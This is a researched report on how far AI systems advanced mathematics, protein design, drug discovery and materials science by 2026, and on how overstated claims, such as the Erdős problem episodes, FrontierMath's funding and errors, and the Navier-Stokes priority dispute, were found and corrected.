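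METR compared new models with old ones but did not compare well-specified tasks with vague ones, so its finding is compatible with equally fast gains on vague tasks, or with none. Lorica (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noting that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and that it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. AI research is an example of such work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do so. AI was apparently already speeding that research up, but this requires less than automating all of it.

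### Protein folding and a fair test

AI has also largely solved at least one long-standing problem in the natural sciences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for about fifty years biologists tried to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years, to test how well anyone could do it.

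Laboratories that have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before publishing the structure. Teams submit their predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes without knowing which team made each prediction. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

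In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, had informally put the level of laboratory methods at about 90. Anyone could trust this result without understanding the system, because the answers were unpublished, so it could not have memorised them, and the organisers rather than DeepMind chose the proteins and counted the failures. None of the famous mathematical results of 2026 came from a test like that. First Proof is the closest equivalent, but its problems already have solutions.

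DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold's success did not carry over automatically even to RNA, a related molecule with far fewer known structures to learn from. When CASP added RNA in 2022, the best groups relied on human expertise and older methods instead of deep learning. AlphaFold was a specialised system trained on some 170,000 measured structures, so its success is not evidence that a model good at mathematics will be good at biology.

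### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

OpenAI tested that more directly in November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how its language models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a target this way.

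The laboratory found that 35 of the 322 designs it tested (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, including at least one for every target. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, points out that the paper introducing RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since the 95 per cent interval for 35 out of 322 is about 8 to 15 per cent. But the figures come from different experiments, and only a test on the same targets in the same laboratory would show which model is better.

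It is also unclear how much of the 10.9 per cent rate is due to GPT-6.2. It designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The rate might have been much lower if the 322 designs had not been selected this way.

A second test started from antibodies and similar molecules that already worked, which is presumably easier than inventing new ones. The model rewrote the parts that attach to the target. Of 182 new sequences for six small antibodies, 128 (70 per cent) still bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs (66 per cent).

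OpenAI also reports that 43.7 per cent of protein designs by its latest internal model met the requirements of MotifBench, a computer test, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody had confirmed these results in a laboratory. In an earlier post about its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI called computer tests of protein models "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

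Still, 10.9 per cent of the general-purpose model's tested designs bound to their targets, which is a real result in biology. Protein design shares some of the advantages of mathematics, since a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates at once and one success may be enough. At that rate, if every target were equally easy, a set of 20 designs would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that binds.

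Most biologists use AI for more routine work than solving open problems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that biologists now acknowledge language models, used for tasks including literature reviews, writing and code, almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

### Drugs in trials

A protein that binds to its target must normally still pass trials for safety (Phase 1), for early signs that it works (Phase 2) and for benefit in a large group of patients (Phase 3) before it becomes a medicine. In a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for AI-discovered molecules up to 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate for the industry. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

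We would expect this if AI were good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but no better than people at choosing biological targets. Only trials in patients can show whether a target was the right one, and each trial takes years. In 2025, the company Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. AI helped choose both its target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the benefit is uncertain. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, and the lead investigator expects approval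 to take three to four years if things go well. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but a smarter model cannot shorten a trial in the same way, because patients' lungs still take months or years to change.

### The dispute over new materials

A dispute over AI-discovered materials also centred on checking. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 381,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of known compounds made of the same atoms, so it should not break down into them. In the issue of *Nature* that carried the GNoME paper, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products by X-ray. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17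 days, and described the compounds as novel.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's stable crystals and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the crystals contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most uses, and many others were obvious variants of known compounds. DeepMind stood by its paper and said other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Both sides may be right, since making a material doesn't show that it is useful.

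Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went further in their criticism of the A-Lab. They reanalysed its X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assume each kind of atom has its own fixed places in the crystal. Many real crystals are disordered, with two similar metals scattered at random over the same places, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered forms can look almost identical. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

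Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did make compounds without human help, but it does not justify calling those compounds "novel".

The problem came back in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with a requested property. Its developers had one crystal made in a laboratory as a demonstration. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was a disordered compound known since 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data, which would make it a rediscovery. In both cases the automatic check tested something slightly different from the claim, much as Lean would accept a proof of the faulty twin prime statement. This mistake is harder to avoid in chemistry because the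 field has no equivalent of Mathlib's carefully reviewed definitions.

### Two readings of the Riemann proof

People who see Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of general ability can point out that Anthropic did not build Claude for mathematics. By Epoch AI's measure, mathematics was a relative weakness of most earlier versions. The work also required other skills, such as writing 17 million lines of working code and keeping a very long argument consistent. Eleven days before the proof came out, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

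Others can read the proof as evidence of a narrow strength. The question had been precise since 1859, Lean could reject every faulty step, and an expert steered the work for weeks. Most jobs have no such question or checker, and only sometimes an expert to guide the work. Three days before the proof appeared, Epoch AI had published the trial in which Fable 5.2 did not meet the staff standard on any task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra, despite its ten advances in mathematics, performed about as well as the older Sol on a broad index of abilities.

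The evidence fits a position between these two. The underlying ability seems fairly general, because the same models do well at mathematics, code and some biology. How reliably they use it depends on whether an external check can catch their mistakes. If so, gains should carry over soonest to work that a computer or a quick experiment can check. The threshold model would then need a separate ability for each kind of work.

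AI models are getting better at open-ended work too, at least at one company. Claude's average in Epoch AI's trials rose from 65 to 82 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, in less than a month, while Astra's stayed at 65. The two trials may not be strictly comparable, but it would be rash to assume that such work will stay out of reach. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Much depends on whether models learn to judge quality. The models in the November trial still preferred their own work when a person's was better. If a model could reliably tell a good research plan from a bad one, it could grade its own practice attempts, and developers could then train it on research plans much as they now train models on proofs.

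## Which claims of progress were wrong or overstated, and how was that found?

Claims about AI and mathematics have failed on each of the five parts. The table lists documented cases for each part, and its last two rows concern the FrontierMath benchmark, a faulty measure that many other claims relied on.

| Part | Claim or belief | What was wrong | Who corrected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
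| New | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The solutions were in published papers | Thomas Bloom | Days at most |
| New | GPT-5.2 was the first to solve Erdős problem 333 | Erdős had settled it in 1977 | A user of Bloom's site | Hours |
| Correct | An AI checker passed 200 answers to Erdős problems | 137 had fundamental flaws | Google DeepMind's team, before publication | About seven weeks |
| Important | The other 63 answers were correct | 50 missed the question Erdős meant | The same team, with outside experts | About seven weeks |
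| The machine's own work | GPT-5.2 solved four Erdős problems by itself | The arguments closely followed earlier human ones | Kevin Barreto, who had helped to obtain them | Weeks |
| Typical | OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath | The version on sale solved about 10% | Epoch AI | Four months |
| Faulty measure | No AI developer had FrontierMath's answers | OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of them | A contractor, then Epoch AI | About two months |
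| Faulty measure | FrontierMath's problems and answers were sound | 42% of the problems had errors | Epoch AI, with AI's help | 19 months |

### Ten problems with published answers

The October 2025 episode began when Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's site one evening and came across problem 339, about sums of whole numbers, which seemed to him too approachable to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which identified a paper containing the answer, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The question came from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so finding the right one by hand would have taken a very long time.

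Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 every problem that the site listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. Sellke announced that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

Sellke's colleagues were less careful. Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had "found a solution", which could mean either looking up a proof or inventing one. The Decoder points out that Bubeck knew which of the two GPT-5 had done. According to Marcus's *Erdosgate*, 100,000 people viewed the post. Kevin Weil then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them "open for decades". He left out Sellke's phrase "listed as", which had been the only hint that the list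 might be out of date.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Seven months later, the company had nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, verify its unit distance proof before announcing it, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

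Some critics understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Sawhney and Sellke's account, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, shows that some answers were harder to find than that. The solution to problem 515, which dates from 1961, was in a 1984 paper that proved a more general theorem, so GPT-5 had to work out that the theorem covered the problem. Problem 1043, from 1958, had been solved by 1961. The model never invented a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Earlier solutions are also easy for people to miss. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before he found the solution in an article with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

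The project also produced one new solution, to problem 848. It combined an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions that three commenters had already made on Bloom's site.

### The same mistake at Christmas

Two months later Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who would soon solve problem 728 with Liam Price, made the same kind of mistake. Early on Christmas morning he posted a proof of problem 333 on Bloom's site. He and Price believed that a language model had, for the first time, solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, Quanta Magazine reports. Barreto admitted the mistake at once, said he had now made it twice, and asked the site's users to search the literature more thoroughly.

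DeepMind's system had found the 1977 solution earlier in December, but the team was holding back its results until it had checked them all. Feng and colleagues count three Erdős problems (281, 333 and 1026) for which somebody announced a new AI solution and an older one then turned up. This rarely happens to human mathematicians. The team's explanation is that many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them, and that people may well have found others but never bothered to publish them.

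In January the team reported five new solutions and eight old ones, but by August Quanta Magazine was reporting four new and nine old. Apparently one more of the "new" solutions had turned out to be old.

Even people who try to exclude published answers can miss one. First Proof's organisers had tested their February problems on language models to check that no solution was available. Within days, somebody found a partial proof for the problem Martin Hairer had contributed, in an archived copy of his website.

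After the October episode, Terence Tao started a community wiki to track AI's contributions to each Erdős problem. It comes with warnings that the problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, that "open" is a provisional label, that some statements contain loopholes, and that people seldom report failed attempts, so nobody should calculate a success rate from the list. In January 2026, Zeyu Zheng published a blog post, *Is AI solving open Erdős problems?*, a "reality check" with case studies of what AI had contributed to the claimed solutions.

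By then, Tao saw a trade-off in the record. When an AI system worked entirely alone, its solution was usually short and used a standard technique, and the literature often already contained a very similar result.

### Wrong proofs, and right answers to the wrong question

Most wrong proofs are caught before they become public claims. DeepMind's system included an AI checker that read each proposed solution and passed 212 of the 700. The mathematicians then found flaws in about two-thirds of the passed solutions they could grade.

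People without such a team have a harder time. During First Proof's first round, the number theorist Daniel Litt looked over the solutions circulating online and found most of them bogus, though a few looked possibly right. OpenAI, which did have mathematicians, lowered its count of probably correct solutions from six to five after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Bloom also sees a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and composed the text. He says no human has read them or ever will. So nobody corrects them, and any list of known errors leaves out claims that nobody thought worth checking.

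When DeepMind's system correctly answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, it had usually misinterpreted a convention. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given the system those explanations. For example, "convolution" can mean combining two sequences over all pairs of numbers that add up to *n*, or over all pairs that multiply to *n*, and choosing the wrong meaning may make the problem trivial.

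Other problem statements were faulty because of an error on the website or in Erdős's own writing. For problem 75, the system correctly solved a nontrivial question, but outside experts told the team it was the wrong one. The website had accurately copied the question from one of Erdős's papers, where he had made the mistake. The team needed people who knew the subject well enough to see what he must have meant. The check of all 700 problems took about seven weeks, from the runs in early December to the paper at the end of January.

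AI can also find such mistakes. In the October search, GPT-5 helped to correct a misprint in the statement of problem 1041.

### Whose idea was it?

When people say that an AI system solved a problem "autonomously", they usually mean that nobody gave it mathematical hints, but the idea may still come from someone else's work. The DeepMind paper's survey classes GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 as autonomous. Barreto, who helped obtain the solutions and co-wrote the paper, stresses in it that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn, an amateur, had posted in the site's discussion of that problem. The other three seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who later wrote a paper exploring them.

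Feng and colleagues call uncredited borrowing from training data "subconscious plagiarism". They read through their system's reasoning to make sure it had not copied three of its solutions directly from the literature, but that check cannot rule out that the system absorbed an idea in training.

Claims of autonomy also tend to leave out what people do before and after the model's answer. Price's method is to ask one chatbot for a proof, have a fresh one check it, and repeat until something looks workable. For problem 1196, on primitive sets, GPT-5.4 Pro's raw output was quite poor, and according to Jared Lichtman it took an expert to understand it (heise online's *Creative solution*). Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof to make its main idea clearer. The idea was still the model's own, but someone without Price's patience or Lichtman's knowledge might not have recognized the same output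 as a proof.

### The o3 score

A claim can be accurate and still mislead about what a system typically does. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath. The score was for Epoch AI's original benchmark of unpublished questions with known answers, not its later collections of open problems. Fortune reported that earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored below 2 per cent.

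OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included a second, much lower score of at most 10 per cent. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11 per cent. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an Epoch AI employee wrote that nobody there knew how OpenAI had got the higher scores, with possibilities including enormous amounts of computing, extra tools and a majority vote over many answers. The staff were "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10 per cent. OpenAI and Epoch AI may also have tested o3 on different questions, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes.

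### Who paid for FrontierMath

The o3 announcement also drew attention to OpenAI's support for FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged that support the same day, but nobody had publicly mentioned it when Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November.

In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the questions posted a complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI had required contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, so that the questions could not leak. Most contributors had assumed that only Epoch AI would see the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder, because its contract had not allowed it to name OpenAI or say that OpenAI had access to the data.

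Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had not done so consistently. So the funding stayed secret for about six weeks after the launch, and OpenAI's access to the answers stayed secret for about two months.

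Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the questions. Several people in the discussion thought this was not enough, because a developer that can run a benchmark freely can try many small variations in training and keep those that raise the score, without training on the answers. Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that the 25 per cent score was legitimate but said he could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on questions whose answers OpenAI did not have. That set of questions was still in preparation when Besiroglu cited it as a safeguard.

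### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

The benchmark's other fault, errors in its problems, put AI at a disadvantage. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that human reviewers originally estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one problem and a faulty statement in another, and it then had AI systems help review the whole set. On 11 May it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI systems had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and Epoch AI published a corrected version on 12 June.

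The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the details:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Mantell and Stewart report that all the models' scores rose and their ranking stayed similar, as you would expect if the old version had been marking right answers wrong. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 to 72.5 per cent on the new one. The errors can account for most of that jump but probably not all of it. If the model could really solve 72.5 per cent of such problems, and the old test marked every right answer to its 19 faulty problems wrong, the model would have scored 0.725 × 31/50, or about 45 per cent, on the old test. The ten-point gap between that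 and its actual score may come from chance, since there are so few problems, or from differences between the two test runs.

The correction also provided some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained on the answers. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have repeated the key's mistakes and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them, but scores rose across the board. This evidence applies to the models of 2026 and not to o3, which nobody seems to have put through the same comparison.

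### When the sceptics were wrong

Anyone who took the old FrontierMath scores at face value underestimated AI, and some experts underestimated it too. In February 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems" in mathematics, and that no language model had yet produced a proof that would cause a stir if it came from a human. OpenAI announced the unit distance result about three months later, on 20 May. That result also didn't fit Tao's trade-off, because the model had worked alone and the result was far from routine.

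Litt's judgments held up better during this period. He assessed each result separately, without predicting the next. In the February article he said that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every result so far, which was fair at the time. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 that spring, he told Nature that this result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

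Some doubters had good reasons that stopped applying. Mathematicians have limited time and avoid long, unpromising calculations, and doubters naturally assumed that a problem mathematicians had failed to solve needed a new idea. In Scientific American, Jacob Tsimerman explained the unit distance proof by saying that AI systems can stay longer "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. It may therefore be worth having a machine try a known method that looks too laborious to a person.

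Mistakes of this kind also take longer to correct. Bloom could refute Weil's post immediately by pointing to existing papers, but nobody could refute the February judgement until an AI system solved a major problem, and by then few people were rereading the article.

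## How much should a developer's own announcement change one's mind?

A developer's announcement is good evidence for claims that outsiders can check quickly and poor evidence for claims they cannot check at all. If a company publishes a faulty proof of a famous theorem, somebody will probably find the fault within days or weeks. But outsiders may never find out if the company understates how much help its system had or leaves out a thousand failures.

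### What a developer gains and risks

A famous solution is worth far more to a developer than the prize attached to it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem and does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. OpenAI was fairly open about the return it wanted instead, writing that it wanted the world to know "what to expect from upcoming models". Customers can read that as product news, investors can read it as a promise of growth, and a researcher with several job offers learns which company has the strongest system.

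According to The Next Web, mathematicians warned policymakers in the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. Harris, who helped write the declaration, adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that optimists and pessimists alike worry about journalists repeating company publicity uncritically. Mathematicians have their own interests, since AI threatens their standing, but that does not make them wrong about the companies' motives.

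Commercial interest also slows checking. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, and more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American.

A developer takes a greater risk with a misleading claim when others can easily catch it. OpenAI's October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems collapsed within days because the solutions were in published papers. Reporting an accurate but flattering number is much safer. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, in OpenAI's own harness, the software that surrounds the model. The same model scored 62.7 per cent in the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Both scores are real, but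 anyone who saw only the higher one would credit the model with what the harness did.

### The race over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's stickiness) and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the condition ∇·*u* = 0 means each piece keeps its volume. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

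The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one settles it. In versions A and B, no outside force acts and the flow always stays smooth. In C and D, a smooth outside force may act and the flow can break down. OpenAI's model proved C and D.

Allowing a force makes a breakdown easier to find, but it does not make the problem trivial, because the force *f* must stay smooth. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then solve the equation for the force that would produce it. Usually that force becomes infinite too, so the infinite speed is unsurprising. For *f* to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly.

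The model achieved this with a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so if the speed doubles while the region's volume falls to an eighth, the energy there halves.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems for most of a year. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration, independent of Anthropic. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's through its programming tool Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean proof that solutions to the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force.

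Their method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had needed a rougher force. Tao (2026), who called the new result "a remarkable achievement", explains that the method repeatedly adds small, fine ripples to a flow. The larger motions amplify each set of ripples exponentially until the ripples dominate the flow, and then the method adds a finer set.

OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose Euler result was not for one of the prize problems. By 5 September OpenAI's agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a Lean version.

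The company contacted the pair the next day and offered a simultaneous release. Buckmaster declined and announced the Euler result on the evening of 7 September. OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

Axios reports that Buckmaster objected to more than the timing. He questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private material in Codex had contributed. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

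OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed their user data to solve the problem. It recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a force. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. That admission deserves more weight than the denials around it. A company would deny copying whether or not it had copied, but it has little reason to volunteer a doubt about its own triumph unless the doubt is real. (Lawyers may have insisted on it, of course.)

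The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American accepted this for the Euler equations, where OpenAI's model had needed no outside force, but reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Mathematicians can settle this by comparing the papers.

Buckmaster was suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying to produce a singularity with a smooth force. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and two of those versions allow a force. The more serious question is what the model absorbed in training, which outsiders cannot check.

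The race also affected the quality of the work. Tao notes that the pair had spent weeks reworking AI-written arguments into acceptable form and then had to release them far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger theorem than OpenAI's. With heavy use of AI, they showed that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force, and they published a Lean version, according to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Their theorem is stronger because zero counts as a smooth force, so a singularity without a force also proves that one can occur when a force is allowed. OpenAI's proof does not establish the unforced case.

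Specialists had thought their strategy might succeed. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao judged the paper technically readable but in need of more work. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also wrote a human-readable proof for the Euler equations without a force.

OpenAI's September headline was correct by the prize's official terms, but a reader who took it to mean that fluids can break down by themselves would not have had enough evidence for that until November.

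### Sponsored trials in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades how a financial stake affects reported findings, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. If 50 in 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

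Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. On most standard measures the reviewers found no difference between sponsored and independent studies, and sponsored ones did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. The bias can enter earlier, when a company picks a weak rival drug, or later, when somebody decides which results to publish. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, which in mathematics would be a reason to read the theorem before the press release.

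In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit. Around that year, researchers were first required to register each trial publicly and name its main outcome before they had the results. Of the 25 later trials, two (8 per cent) showed a benefit.

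If the treatments were equally good in both periods, about six in seven of the earlier successes came from researchers' freedom to choose what to report. That is an upper limit, because ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, leaving less for a new drug to add. But about half of the later trials found a benefit on a measure other than the declared one, and without registration researchers might have presented those trials as successes. Since public money paid for the trials, the study also shows that people with no product to sell report selectively. Alpöge, Buckmaster and university mathematicians also have reputations to gain.

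Mathematics differs from drug trials in one respect. A drug that does nothing will still appear to work on about one measure in 20 by luck, so reporting only the best of 20 measures can make a false claim look true. Lean does not accept a wrong proof by luck, however many are attempted. Selective reporting in mathematics therefore does little to weaken the claim that a proof is correct, but it does distort the picture of what the system typically does. Developers could remedy this by publishing their list of problems before they start, much as researchers register drug trials.

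### From odds to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. For a genuine result *G*, a flawed one *F* and an announcement *A*:

P(*G* | *A*) / P(*F* | *A*) = P(*G*) / P(*F*) × P(*A* | *G*) / P(*A* | *F*).

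Suppose a company's system has drafted 1,000 proofs of well-known conjectures, of which 200 are correct and 800 have a fatal flaw. These numbers are invented. The odds that a given draft is correct are 1 to 4. The company announces 60 per cent of the correct drafts and, because its staff miss some errors, 25 per cent of the flawed ones. The likelihood ratio for an announcement is therefore 60/25, or 2.4.

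Later, outsiders confirm a formal proof for 90 per cent of the genuine results the company announced. They also wrongly confirm 0.9 per cent of the flawed ones, for example because nobody noticed a slip in the formal statement. A genuine result is therefore 100 times as likely to be confirmed as a flawed one.

| Stage | Genuine | Flawed | Odds | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
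| Draft | 200 | 800 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Announcement | 120 | 200 | 0.6 to 1 | 37.5% |
| Confirmed formal proof | 108 | 1.8 | 60 to 1 | 98.4% |

After the developer's announcement alone, the proof is still more likely to be wrong than right. Nearly all of the increase in confidence comes from the formal proof. A second news story about the same announcement adds no evidence, since the newspaper would have printed it whether or not the proof was correct.

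This result depends heavily on how cautious the company is. If it checked so carefully that it announced only 2.5 per cent of its flawed drafts, the ratio would be 24, and the announcement alone would raise the probability to 86 per cent. If it announced everything, the ratio would be 1 and the announcement would not change the probability. An announcement is informative because the company fears being caught in an error, so the same company can be believable about the parts of a claim where an error would be exposed, but not about other parts.

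Starting odds of 1 to 4 would be much too pessimistic for a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026. Five weeks after the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn only three of its 722 papers, although outsiders had not checked all the others.

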